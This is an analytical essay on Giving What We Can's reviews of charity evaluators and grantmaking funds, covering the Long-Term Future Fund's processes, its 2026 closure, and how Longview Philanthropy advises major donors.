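Most of the questions were about process. A good process is some evidence of good grants, and often the only evidence available within a week or two. But an evaluator could have sensible forms, scores and meetings and still be wrong about which projects help.

The researchers then asked for private documents, and some evaluators shared far more than others. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities and makes grants, shared 287 of the 324 applications to its 2024 grant program, along with its staff's scores and reasoning. Longview gave only partial access to the files on some of its grants and had anonymized key considerations in others. Researchers who have nearly all the applications can look for patterns and choose which grants to check, but they can't tell whether a few incomplete files are typical.

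The researchers used these documents to identify the uncertainties that would decide the result, which they called cruxes. One crux for EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund was whether its scores seemed to track marginal cost-effectiveness. They sent the cruxes to the evaluator for comment, sometimes changed them in response, and investigated until they felt able to justify a decision. They also shared their thinking along the way, partly to help the evaluator improve.

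Giving What We Can involved outside experts more from 2024. They had only commented on a draft of the ECF evaluation, but for the ACE review in *Evaluating Evaluators 2024*, Whitfield (2024) consulted them on both the cruxes and the findings. In fields this small, the people who know enough to comment often work for a competitor. Two of the three people who commented on the ECF draft came from Founders Pledge, which ran its own catastrophic risks fund, and Whitfield's experts included someone from the Animal Welfare Fund, which he was comparing with ACE.

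Giving What We Can's researchers spent an average of about 10 working days on each evaluator in 2023 and 2024, and about 20 in 2025. Planning, correspondence and writing took up much of that time. The six reviews in 2023 therefore took about 60 working days, or roughly three months of one person's time. Giving What We Can used them to decide where to send its donors in three causes.

The researchers also lacked deep expertise in most of the fields they covered, so they tried to concentrate on matters an outsider could judge, such as whether a grantmaker considered who else might fund a project. This approach is of limited use in AI safety, where an outsider can see that a fund's managers asked two specialists about a proposal but has to trust the specialists' assessment of it.

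### What an evaluator has to show

The researchers originally asked whether an evaluator "reliably recommended and/or granted to the most cost-effective funding opportunities" under a sufficiently plausible worldview. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet this standard, taken literally, because it would have to know that no better opportunity existed anywhere.

Townsend explained that the team had meant something weaker: among the options it had evaluated, there should be "no clear superior alternative that seems more cost-effective, ex-ante" (judging by what people could know before seeing the results). Because this wording was unwieldy, the published reports instead referred to evaluators "best able to help donors maximise their impact".

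The weaker test is much easier to pass when nobody can measure results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers can tell that one health charity saves 180 to 220 lives per $1 million and another saves 100 to 140. The second is clearly worse, so it fails. If reviewers can say only that each of two AI safety funds saves between 1 and 1,000 lives for the same amount, both pass because neither is clearly better, even though one may be far better than the other.

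By 2024 the bar had two forms, which Whitfield set out:

- **Where Giving What We Can already relied on an evaluator in the same cause**, it compared the newcomer's recommendations, or the grants it would make with extra money, with those of the existing choice.
- **Where it relied on nobody**, the newcomer had to be "plausibly recommending" opportunities among the best for its stated worldview, compared with anything else that donors could easily support.

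An evaluator in global health therefore has to compete with GiveWell, which has more staff, more money and decades of medical trials to draw on, while the first evaluator in a neglected cause may have no competitors. In the 2023 question session, the team acknowledged that an evaluator's recommendations could be the best available "even if we weren't particularly impressed by the quality of the work".

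This follows from the aim of giving each donor the best option under that donor's worldview. If a donor will give to a cause anyway, the only fund in it may be worth recommending despite its faults. But this means a recommendation depends as much on what other funds are available as on the quality of the fund itself.

The team also had to decide which worldviews were plausible enough to serve, and Townsend admitted that it had no strong justification for where it drew the line. One questioner asked what the team would tell a donor with $1 million who had no preferred cause and wanted to defer completely. Townsend said it would probably suggest splitting the money equally between its funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. He would have given everything to the Risks and Resilience Fund, but he didn't think his own views should determine what the team told others.

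### The bar outside catastrophic risks

The table shows the decisions from the three rounds.

| Year | Global health | Animal welfare | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GiveWell approved; Happier Lives Institute review left unfinished | Animal Welfare Fund approved; ACE's grants and charity recommendations refused | LTFF and ECF approved |
| 2024 | Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund refused | ACE's grants approved; its charity recommendations refused again | No reviews |
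| 2025 | GiveWell approved again; Happier Lives Institute refused | No reviews | No reviews |

ACE's grant program, Movement Grants, failed Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation because it looked slightly worse than the Animal Welfare Fund. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the program might have passed if that fund hadn't existed. The researchers thought ACE gave too much priority to countries with little animal advocacy, which led it to make small local grants with no clear way to grow. They also thought it spread its money too thinly. It funded about a quarter of its applicants, but gave only about a tenth of those the full amount they requested. It had capped grants at $50,000 each and $150,000 in total per organization.

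ACE removed the caps and became more selective, funding about a tenth of its applicants in 2024. Whitfield then checked whether the other problem remained. He found that the neglect of a country's animals counted for only about 3% of an applicant's score. The share of money going to sub-Saharan Africa had dropped from 33% to 8%, which he considered weak to moderate evidence of a change in approach. He gave more weight to the grants themselves, and read the reasoning behind three, in Thailand, Hungary and Ghana.

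Whitfield also looked into why seven of ACE's grants were for exactly $50,000, in case the old cap was still operating informally. Of the six recipients he had information on, five had asked for that amount, and ACE had considered giving the sixth less. He concluded that he could no longer justify a preference between ACE's grants and the Animal Welfare Fund's, so Giving What We Can recommended both.

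ACE's charity recommendations failed Giving What We Can's evaluation twice. The main criticism in 2024 was that ACE mostly assessed what charities were already doing, when a donor needs to know what they would do with more money. In its response, published with *GWWC’s 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), ACE promised to put more effort into modeling cost-effectiveness, but said that extra money usually went to expanding existing programs. It also suspected that its detailed public reviews had put it at a disadvantage, because the criticism seemed to be based more on them than on its internal decisions. That possibility is troubling for a project meant to improve accountability, because an evaluator that publishes its reasoning gives reviewers more to criticize.

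Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund was easier to test, because it had set itself a numerical bar. It made grants only if a rough calculation showed them to be at least 10 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. The reviewers looked closely at three fairly large grants, expecting these to be among the more careful ones, and found a serious problem with each:

- One estimate contained an extra zero. Founders Pledge had found the mistake itself when it considered another grant to the same organization, and correcting it reduced the estimate from 42 times GiveDirectly to 12.
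- Another applied the death rate for all children to a program that helped only those above a certain age. Most child deaths happen in the first few months of life, so this overstated the benefit by about 50%. Correcting it took the grant below the bar.
- The third assumed a 35% chance that a new technology would be widely adopted, with little justification. Founders Pledge used 25% about six months later, without explaining why, and at 25% the original grant would also have missed the bar.

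The researcher who had run the fund had recently left, and there was little internal review to catch such mistakes in future. Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* said the evidence didn't justify calling the fund as good as GiveWell, but it didn't call the fund worse. One commenter thought this was too generous because all three checks had turned up something significant.

The departed researcher took responsibility for most of the errors but disputed the test. She had meant the calculations as quick aids to decisions, and thought a small grant shouldn't need as much evidence as one worth millions. Several of the young organizations she had backed later won GiveWell's support, and she worried that reviews like this would push grantmakers toward large, safe grants. The reviewers replied that many of those successes came from one source of new charities, which might not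 supply many more. They also thought it fair to check the calculations because the fund made no grants without them.

Her argument closely resembles the LTFF's defense of its own seed funding. But the LTFF relied on its managers' scores, which reviewers can't check for arithmetic errors. The fund that calculated explicit estimates was therefore at greater risk of failing a review, even though such estimates are easier to correct.

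The Happier Lives Institute came closest to passing. Giving What We Can's researchers had abandoned their 2023 review of it because finishing did not seem worthwhile. They reviewed it again in 2025 and called the decision unusually difficult. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* gives three reasons for not passing the institute.

The institute recommends charities that treat depression to donors who care more about improving lives than saving them. Its model of the Against Malaria Foundation dated from 2022, and its later evaluation of a malnutrition charity used different assumptions. When Giving What We Can's reviewers put the newer assumptions into the malaria model, bednets came out about as cost-effective as the institute's top recommendations. The reviewers also thought the institute gave too little weight to poor attendance and smaller-than-expected effects at one of its recommended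 charities, and they wanted clearer criteria for recommending charities.

In its reply to Giving What We Can's announcement (2025), the institute accepted that its assumptions were inconsistent, but it did not accept that bednets were as good as therapy. It had direct data on how therapy affects people's wellbeing but no comparable data for malaria. It also pointed out that it was being compared with GiveWell, which it called a high hurdle.

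GiveWell also had to pass the evaluation again. The reviewers checked one of its top charities and two smaller grants, and found that GiveWell had made progress on all three weaknesses they had identified in 2023.

Giving What We Can has made at least one exception to its own rules. It doesn't evaluate charities, and in 2023 it had just declined to rely on ACE. It still recommended The Humane League's campaigns for better treatment of chickens that year, because it wanted donors to have at least one alternative to the Animal Welfare Fund. It based this on ACE's recommendation of the group, reports by Founders Pledge and Rethink Priorities that were more than four years old, and a referral from Open Philanthropy. It hadn't reviewed Founders Pledge, Rethink Priorities or Open Philanthropy. When ACE's grants became an alternative in 2024, Giving What We Can dropped The Humane League but stressed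 that its opinion of the group's work hadn't changed.

### Are the standards equal?

Giving What We Can gave much vaguer reasons for recommending the catastrophic-risk funds than for refusing the others. It credited the LTFF with "a good basic process" for selecting grants, and Longview with "solid grantmaking processes" and grants that seemed plausibly very cost-effective. It added that it didn't know of any clearly better option than either. It said the same of the Animal Welfare Fund, but only after comparing that fund's grants with ACE's and finding a difference. Townsend couldn't make a useful comparison between the LTFF and the ECF, so he recommended both.

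The reviewers rejected Founders Pledge's global health fund because they weren't sure it was as good as GiveWell. In catastrophic risks, they approved two funds because they weren't sure which was better. Both decisions follow from the bar, but they mean that the amount of evidence behind a recommendation can vary greatly.

After the 2024 round, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they had assumed the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell or ACE, partly because Giving What We Can presented its recommendations side by side. They learned otherwise only by looking into the fund's grants. Founders Pledge's health fund had failed because of specific errors, while the LTFF had passed a review full of warnings about limited access, limited expertise and conflicts of interest. The commenter suggested putting a small label beside the riskier funds, with a link to an explanation.

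Townsend, who had written both catastrophic-risk reviews and had since left Giving What We Can, replied that the aim was to give donors the highest expected impact under their own worldview, which might not be the most thoroughly researched option. He thought a donor who was very worried about AI would probably still want to give to the LTFF or the ECF, even if neither was evaluated as well as GiveWell's charities. He saw no easy way to improve the presentation and feared that warning labels could make the funds look worse than they were.

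His reply is a good answer to people who think the funds should have been held to GiveWell's standard, because no AI safety fund could have met it and donors committed to the cause would have been left with no advice. But it doesn't help donors who haven't chosen a cause and assume the same word means the same degree of checking. Giving What We Can has such donors in mind when it suggests splitting donations equally between its three funds. A label could show them how much the reviewers had been able to verify, without calling the fund bad or risky.

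The information was public but not prominent. Each review listed its limitations, and the program's general description included a warning that confidence varied between causes. Its example was animal welfare, so a donor interested in AI had to open the individual reviews to learn that the warning applied there too.

Another commenter worried that the gap would grow as evaluators in global health and animal welfare became more rigorous while those in other causes stayed the same. The current team answered that its reviews put pressure on evaluators in every cause. The team compares several evaluators in each cause, so an evaluator is less likely to stay recommended if a competitor improves and it doesn't.

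There is good evidence of this pressure in animal welfare. ACE changed its grantmaking after the reviewers refused to approve it, and they approved it a year later. The Happier Lives Institute also promised improvements, though it had already planned many of them. But the pressure depends on repeat reviews and on a competitor that might win. The reviewers examined no catastrophic-risk fund in 2024 or 2025. They had already approved the LTFF and the ECF, and the only obvious challenger was still waiting for its first review.

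In 2024, Giving What We Can gave some preference to evaluators on which it expected to reach a justifiable conclusion in the ten days available. That is sensible, but it tends to postpone the fields where conclusions are hardest to justify. At the end of 2025, it named the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund among its next priorities for re-evaluation, and both funds closed the following year.

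## Giving What We Can's assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, when few other funders made grants for AI safety. By 2023 it was well known as a place where people with small, early-stage projects could apply for money without an introduction. It was also growing faster than its managers could handle.

### How the fund worked

In 2020 the fund took applications in three rounds, with about 50 in each. Asya Bergal became its chair in February 2021 and opened it to applications at any time. EA Funds said it would consider requests for as little as $1,000 or as much as $500,000, for purposes such as scholarships, career exploration and extra pay for poorly paid academics. It also let grantees stay anonymous.

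Far more people applied, and the fund said yes more often.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

The higher success rate may partly reflect better applicants, but money was also easier to get for much of 2022. The fund raised its bar for funding at the end of that year. It estimates that it would have rejected 28% of its earlier 2022 grants under the new bar.

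Most of the people making these decisions had other jobs. Managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. In 2023 EA Funds announced that she would step down as chair as part of an effort to separate the two organizations.

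If six managers each worked three to ten hours a week, they had a combined one to three and a half hours for each of the roughly 17 applications that arrived weekly, including time spent answering emails and consulting experts.

The fund's formal procedure averages managers' scores, which range from −5 to +5. Bergal wrote in 2023 that most applications were looked at by only one manager, with the chair providing a second opinion, so for many grants the average was probably close to one person's view.

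When managers did disagree, the fund favored enthusiasm over consensus. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' report on the grants from May 2023 to March 2024 describes a $99,330 grant to a nonprofit that maintains websites and other tools for people interested in AI safety. The manager in charge strongly supported it, but two others who examined it in detail weren't convinced. They worried that the nonprofit was running too many projects and might give newcomers a poor first impression of the field. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

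The fund generally leaned toward funding a grant if one manager was very excited about it and the rest were neutral, because it thought this was a better way to find highly successful grants. Averaging the managers' scores can have the same effect. At the 2.9 threshold the fund used in August 2023, scores of 5, 2 and 2 would be enough because they average 3, while three scores of 2.5 would not.

Many grants went to individuals. Zhang and colleagues highlighted several, including $1,500 for computing time, $40,680 for nine months of a Stanford master's degree, and $121,575 for a year of Rob Miles's videos and other outreach.

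### What Giving What We Can concluded

In November 2023, Giving What We Can made the LTFF a "top-rated fund" and gave three reasons:

- It had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them.
- It could use much more money, so an extra donation was more likely to be cost-effective.
- The researchers didn't know of a clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks.

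The researchers also found that the fund needed to record more, better and more varied reasoning about its grants, and to answer applicants faster. They attributed both problems mainly to the fund's difficulty in keeping up with the growth in applications, and said its managers knew this and were working on it.

Townsend, who wrote the report, acknowledged serious limits in the evaluation. The fund was not set up for outside evaluation, so the researchers saw only some of the relevant information. They had little direct expertise in catastrophic risks and little access to experts. They also had conflicts of interest, because Giving What We Can and EA Funds were projects of the same charity, Effective Ventures, at the time.

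More expertise would have been of limited help. Townsend's *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (2023), the companion to the LTFF report, notes that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. Townsend called that evaluation a minimum viable product and said readers would still have to trust the researchers' judgement to a significant extent.

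The ten-day schedule alone ruled out a thorough check of the grants. If the researchers had spent half of that time reading about LTFF grants, at two hours each, they would have covered 20, or about 8% of those made in the year to March 2023.

### Good process, unknown results

None of the three published reasons concerns what the fund's grantees had achieved. Giving What We Can did comment on grants when it summarized its other reviews that year, saying that the Animal Welfare Fund's recent marginal grants were good enough and that Longview's process had generally worked as intended in the grants it examined. For the LTFF, it mentioned only the applicants and the process.

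The thin records therefore matter more than they appear to in a list of suggested improvements. Reviewers need a manager's written reasoning to judge whether the manager chose well. Without it, they can confirm that the fund has a form, a score and a threshold, but they can't tell whether the score was sensible.

Giving What We Can was itself cautious about judging grants by the process behind them. It thought the LTFF's processes had more room for improvement than Longview's, but it didn't conclude that Longview made more cost-effective grants. That caution is reasonable, and by the same reasoning, a good basic process doesn't guarantee good grants.

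Some old evidence about results came from Nuño Sempere, who in 2021 looked up what had happened to 23 LTFF grants from late 2018 and early 2019, worth about $800,000 in total. Six had done better than he expected, five had done about as well as he expected, and six had disappointed or failed. He found too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money.

Sempere judged each grant mainly against its own purpose. He counted a $39,000 grant to Miles as a success because the average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, although nobody knew how many viewers had gone on to do anything about AI safety. One commenter pointed out that Sempere's results were consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the fund's impact. By 2023 the fund had many new managers and was making several times as many grants, so the old results were a weak guide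 to its newer grants.

The managers could have made later checks easier by recording what they expected from each grant. When a donor asked whether they did, Oliver Habryka said they had sometimes written informal notes but had no formal system. Writing useful forecasts about his own organization took him at least five to ten hours, far more than the fund could spend on a typical application.

Another manager suggested using the fund's existing scores to find grants on which managers had disagreed widely, then checking whether it had been right to back one person's enthusiasm. This would have tested one of the fund's most distinctive habits with little effort. When Zhang and colleagues defended the habit in 2024, they relied instead on the general argument for hits-based giving.

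Their report includes some outcomes, which came too late for the assessment. The $1,500 grant led to a published paper and a benchmark for testing whether models trained to follow easy instructions also follow hard ones. The Stanford student published several papers, got into four of the six PhD programs he applied to, and graduated early enough that he didn't spend the whole grant. Anyone can verify results like these, and a reviewer could have collected dozens in a few days.

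The value of the results is much harder to judge. The fund had supported independent researchers working on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding recognizable concepts inside an AI model. Zhang thought their work and Anthropic's on this method was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed with his description and considered Anthropic's work, published around the same time, much more valuable. Zhang wasn't fully convinced but said he lacked the expertise to settle the matter, and a generalist reviewer with ten days would have been no better able to settle it.

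### Room for more money

Giving What We Can had stronger evidence for its claim that the LTFF could use more money. In the spring of 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month, and by July 3 it had slightly less than that in reserve. It had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its bar. Extra money would therefore probably go to projects that managers had already judged worth funding.

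This argument still depends on the managers' scores. It shows that the next grant would be almost as good as the last one by their standards, but not that either is a good use of money.

It also went out of date quickly. By their 2024 report, Zhang and colleagues had lowered the fund's bar to about where it had been in early 2023. The fund had earlier published a list of hypothetical grants it would narrowly reject. They now told donors to read it as a list of grants the fund would narrowly accept. Giving What We Can kept the same recommendation, although additional donations would now fund different grants.

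### No clearly better alternative

The LTFF was one of only three expert-run funds open to ordinary donors, along with Longview's fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge. Townsend named several other funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but most didn't take money from the public. Ordinary donors could also use Manifund, a platform for finding projects, but it didn't provide expert evaluation.

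The researchers reviewed the first two and couldn't tell which was better. They acknowledged in a footnote that they hadn't reviewed the Founders Pledge fund. They hoped to review it in 2024 but didn't.

If nothing was known about which of the three funds was best, there was a one in three chance that the best one was the fund nobody had examined. "We don't know of any clearly better alternative" was true, but it would also have been true if the researchers had examined none of the funds, so it did not show that a better fund was unlikely to exist.

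In the researchers' defense, they had to advise donors before the end-of-year giving season. They disclosed that they hadn't fully compared the LTFF with the other available funds, and tried to make up for this by listing promising alternatives on their platform. Their evidence was good enough to call the LTFF a reasonable choice for donors already committed to this cause, but "top-rated" suggests that they had completed the comparison.

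### The chair's own criticisms

Bergal had already described the fund's problems candidly when she announced that she was leaving. She thought the fund had been good for the world overall, and listed grants she considered great, including early support for the research training program SERI MATS. She had no particular reason to think its grants had gotten worse, but she said the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable as it grew.

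The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 complained of hearing nothing for four months despite sending two emails.

This wasn't especially slow for philanthropy. An experienced fundraiser guessed that a two-month response would be faster than about 80% of foundations manage. But a charity with savings can wait two months more easily than a researcher deciding whether to accept another job.

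Giving What We Can described the problem as limited capacity. Bergal thought the fund's structure was also at fault. Its managers had demanding jobs elsewhere and no formal boss at the fund, so it was hard to rely on them to work regular hours or meet deadlines. Her switch to open applications had made this worse, because managers now had to keep track of many separate deadlines instead of setting aside time for each round. The collapse of FTX then brought more applicants and harder decisions. She felt the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

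The criticism that managers rarely discussed grants with each other is more serious than the one about slow replies, because less discussion means fewer chances to notice a mistake. It may also be why Giving What We Can asked for more diverse reasoning in the records.

The lack of public explanations was partly deliberate. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports because managers were overwhelmed, and had moved to a simple database of grants. She hoped managers would still write reports voluntarily, but most didn't. She had also let grantees opt out of public reporting, and 52 of them, with grants worth $1.41 million, did so between January 2022 and April 2023. She still thought it was right to prioritize making more good grants over explaining them.

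Donors could reasonably accept that trade for public reports, which take time to write and may embarrass grantees. Poor internal records are harder to excuse, because private notes don't expose anyone and the fund needed them to learn from its own decisions. After Giving What We Can announced that it would recommend the Long-Term Future Fund, one commenter pointed out that the fund published its reasons for only a tiny minority of grants.

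A former manager who replied to Bergal raised a concern that doesn't appear among the faults in Giving What We Can's summary. They had become skeptical of a system that mainly moved money within existing social circles, with relatively little supervision. They wanted the fund to recruit more widely and to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise.

### Why the managers closed it

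Parikh announced the closure in August 2026. The fund had made roughly a third of its grants, and given out a quarter of its total grant money, in the year to March 2023.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh, speaking only for himself, gave three main reasons for closing the fund. Other funders had set up large programs for technical research, policy work and career changes, so the LTFF was no longer one of the few places to apply. He and the other managers also had better uses for their time. Many of the grants that excited him most were also legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund.

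Other funders had arrived fairly recently, or at least the view that they had was recent. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, written after the fund's 2024 report, argued that comprehensive replacements were unlikely to appear soon because proposed alternatives often failed quickly or turned out narrower than planned. It estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten person-years of work and suggested that this was close to the smallest useful budget for the fund's goals.

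The arrival of other funders can only be part of the explanation, because on the day the LTFF announced its closure, EA Funds launched a successor to make similar grants and said that this kind of early-stage funding needed many more funders. The newer funders made it easier for Parikh and his colleagues to leave, but the other two reasons better explain why they wanted to.

The legal problems made it harder for the fund to back individuals, which was central to its purpose and what it was known for. Grants to individuals and companies, or for work close to politics, took a disproportionate amount of time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Parikh noticed that he had begun to limit what he would consider. After a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds said in its *Evaluation Process Update* that it was giving priority to registered charities, and it asked everyone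 else, including individuals, to allow extra time. Parikh thought the Centre's caution was reasonable, but he didn't want to work under it. The successor can still make such grants, and EA Funds says it is trying to reduce the friction.

Parikh questioned the usual remedy for the faults found in 2023, which is to have people manage the fund full-time. Bergal had suggested a full-time chair, among other options, and the successor has a full-time team. Parikh agreed that full-time staff are useful for processing small grants. But he thought people who only make grants lose touch with research and with building organizations, and find it hard to develop deep enough views to back good ideas that others overlook. The LTFF had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they hoped to fund.

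If Parikh is right, the slow replies and thin notes resulted partly from having busy specialists make the decisions. A full-time team should fix both faults, but that wouldn't show that it chooses better projects. Giving What We Can could measure response times from outside, but it had little means of judging the quality of the grants, where the benefit Parikh describes would appear.

### The last $3.7 million

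The fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed. Its managers kept control of about $2.8 million to spend on existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. They gave the remaining $0.9 million or so to the fund's successor so that it could begin making grants before raising its own money. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* describes this transfer as a positive signal, since the managers could have granted the money themselves.

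Most of the managers' share was to go through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just launched. Its evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. If several funders want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if the LTFF were giving away $2.8 million and another funder $11.2 million, the LTFF would pay $20,000 toward a $100,000 project that both wanted to support.

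This stops funders from holding back in the hope that someone else will pay. As a result, some of the LTFF's money may also go to projects that others would have funded in full, which frees those funders' money for something else. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from funders including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Previous programs had used the same method to distribute more than $100 million.

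According to *Lightcone Commons*, the platform normally charges funders 3% and pays evaluators 2% of the grants they recommend. Lightcone waived both fees for the LTFF to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. The two fees would have come to $140,000 on the full $2.8 million.

A commenter on Parikh's announcement welcomed the waiver but was more concerned that, in such a small field, many of the people receiving money would be friends or former colleagues of those giving it away. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

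The managers' ties to the two destinations are another concern. Habryka, an LTFF manager, ran the platform and planned to take part in its first round. Parikh also planned to take part and had agreed to advise the successor. Some managers would continue to make grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which was contributing to the same round. Even without fees, the LTFF's money helped Habryka's new platform start with a larger budget.

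There is still a good case for the managers keeping most of the money under their control. Parikh argued that this was the most faithful way to spend it because donors had trusted these particular people. Handing all of it to strangers would have removed the conflicts of interest, but also the judgement donors had chosen to rely on. The managers could reduce the remaining problem by publishing which grants went to people they knew and who had recused themselves from each decision.

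### A record that belongs to people

If the LTFF's record was due to its managers, as Parikh argued, then evaluating a fund means evaluating the people running it at the time, and the evaluation becomes less useful as they leave.

The LTFF's managers were already changing when Giving What We Can assessed it. Bergal had planned to step down by the end of October 2023, weeks before the recommendation appeared. Six people wrote the fund's report on its grants up to April 2023, and nine wrote the next one, five of them new. Several experienced managers stayed, including Habryka and Parikh, so the fund kept some of the judgement behind its earlier grants. But the recommendation stood for almost three years without another review.

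When the whole team changed in 2026, Giving What We Can treated this as a reason to start again. The same reasoning would justify at least a brief review whenever a fund replaces its chair or a large part of its team.

Reviewers can learn little from a description of the scoring system about whether the people giving the scores have good judgement. To assess that, they would need to know which manager championed each grant, what that manager expected, and what happened afterwards. The LTFF had the scores, but its written reasoning was thin and it had published few results.

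Even with complete records, judging individual managers would be difficult. Suppose each of one manager's grants has a 10% chance of becoming a big success, and each of another's has a 5% chance. Over 30 grants, the better manager would average three successes, but the worse one would have nearly a one in five chance of getting at least three. Many managers would leave before they had made enough grants for anyone to tell which were better.

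Reviewers could learn more by reading the reasoning behind both failed and successful projects, and by asking specialists to assess that reasoning without knowing how the projects turned out. This would take considerably more than ten days. The resulting verdict would also apply only to a few named people, so Giving What We Can would have to withdraw or renew it as they left.

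## Longview Philanthropy's advice to major donors

Longview Philanthropy's clients can question its grantmakers, read their reasoning and turn down their recommendations, whereas donors to the LTFF had no contact with the managers they relied on. Longview gives free advice to people who donate more than $1 million a year, and other philanthropists cover its costs. When it closed its public fund in 2026, it explained in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that its "comparative advantage lies in advising major donors".

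Longview Philanthropy directed more than $50 million and supported over 50 projects in 2025 through its funds and its advice to individuals. The public fund collected $1.5 million that year, equal to about 3% of the total. Longview expected to grow further in 2026.

### What clients receive

Some clients know little about AI, so Longview often begins by teaching them. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* lists expert-led courses, residential summits and help with planning donations among Longview's services. Longview then recommends grants, checks the recipients, helps with payment and reports on the results. It also holds invitation-only meetings of philanthropists and experts. According to Longview Philanthropy's *About*, all three donors whom Longview introduced to the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, have signed it.

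A client may learn about the risks from AI from Longview, meet experts Longview has chosen, and then ask Longview where to give. This gives Longview far more influence over its clients than a charity evaluator has over its readers. Giving What We Can believes that most of Longview's impact comes from helping major donors, but it has evaluated Longview only as a grantmaker and has not assessed how it teaches donors.

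In 2025 Longview extended part of the service to people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accept the case for it. They get an introductory call, the AI team's top recommendations and access to a private fund. Longview tries to match them with projects that the largest donors probably won't fund in full, that need donors from a particular country or industry, or that would benefit from more donors.

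Longview argued that filling such gaps could make a donation several times as valuable as more money from existing donors. This is plausible in some cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a group needs $1 million, but its main funder will give only half, which is enough to achieve a fifth of its plan. A client who gives the other $500,000 makes the remaining four-fifths possible, which is four times what the main funder's money achieves. But the client's donation achieves very little if someone else would have filled the gap a month later.

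### How Longview chooses a grant

Longview Philanthropy starts with problems rather than organizations. Its *Grantmaking* describes a search for problems that are huge, neglected and open to quick progress, then for the parts of each field where more money would help most. Before COVID-19, for example, Longview sought out projects on faster vaccine production.

Its staff and their network of experts then draw up a longlist of projects. Such a list will tend to miss people the network doesn't know, and Longview has two partial remedies. One is that its grantmakers also look for people to start new projects, according to its job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker*.

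The other is the open call for proposals. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million in total for devices that could help enforce export controls on AI chips, protect models from theft or verify that countries are complying with an agreement on AI. In 2026, Longview's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited proposals to stop a small group from using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year and offered separate funding for individuals who wanted to move into the field.

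Staff investigate the most promising projects in two stages. First they ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, what has to be true for it to work, what would happen without Longview's recommendation, and how competent the key people are. They also ask why the grant might fail or do harm. In the second stage they try to answer the remaining questions, settle the budget and write down concrete predictions.

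For example, one of the twelve priorities in the 2026 call was detecting "secret loyalties", where a model covertly serves one person or group. The theory of change for such a project might be that it invents a test, AI companies use the test, and someone finds and removes a hidden loyalty before the model is widely used. The case against is that a government could use some of the same tools to control how companies train their models. Longview Philanthropy told applicants to consider this risk carefully, and more generally to say how their work could be misused or make other extreme risks worse.

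When Townsend reviewed Longview for Giving What We Can in 2023, he found that its outside advisors often joined discussions of the arguments for and against a grant. This allowed Longview to fund technical work that its own staff weren't qualified to assess. Longview now has more specialists of its own. Its AI grantmaking team grew from two people in early 2025 to ten in November 2026, some of them responsible for a single subject such as AI security.

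Longview recommends a grant if at least two team members consider it exceptional. The LTFF was often willing to back one manager's enthusiasm. Suppose a fund sees equal numbers of excellent and weak projects, and each grantmaker gets excited about 60% of the excellent ones and 20% of the weak ones. If one grantmaker reviews each project and decides alone, the fund backs three excellent projects for every weak one. If two review each project independently and both have to be excited, the fund backs 36% of the excellent projects and 4% of the weak ones. That raises the ratio to nine to one, but the fund misses nearly two-thirds of the excellent projects. Colleagues who read the same file and consult the same experts aren't really independent, so the gain in accuracy is probably smaller.

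In 2023 Longview ranked projects informally and funded the best, after considering whether to save the money or offer a project to another funder. Unlike the LTFF, it had no minimum score. Townsend first saw this as a possible weakness, but Longview persuaded him that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and that keeping a scoring system up to date would take time away from finding and investigating projects. Longview said it would reconsider if it began making many more grants. The argument for direct comparison is weaker now, because ten people with separate specialties can't keep an informal ranking in their heads as easily as two can.

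The client then receives a written report with the main evidence, numerical predictions and a plan for monitoring the grant. Longview also includes the best case against the grant and explains why it recommends the grant anyway. The report gives clients much more information than donors to most pooled funds see, so they can disagree with specific points.

If the client agrees, Longview checks that the recipient is properly registered, looks at how its board works and asks about major changes ahead. The client can pay from a foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account of money already set aside for charity), or Longview can pay from one of its own funds. Recipients sign for the money and agree to answer questions later.

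Staff check in regularly after a grant. They ask whether it has made the world better, how it compares with their expectations and whether they would make it again. A renewal requires a new investigation.

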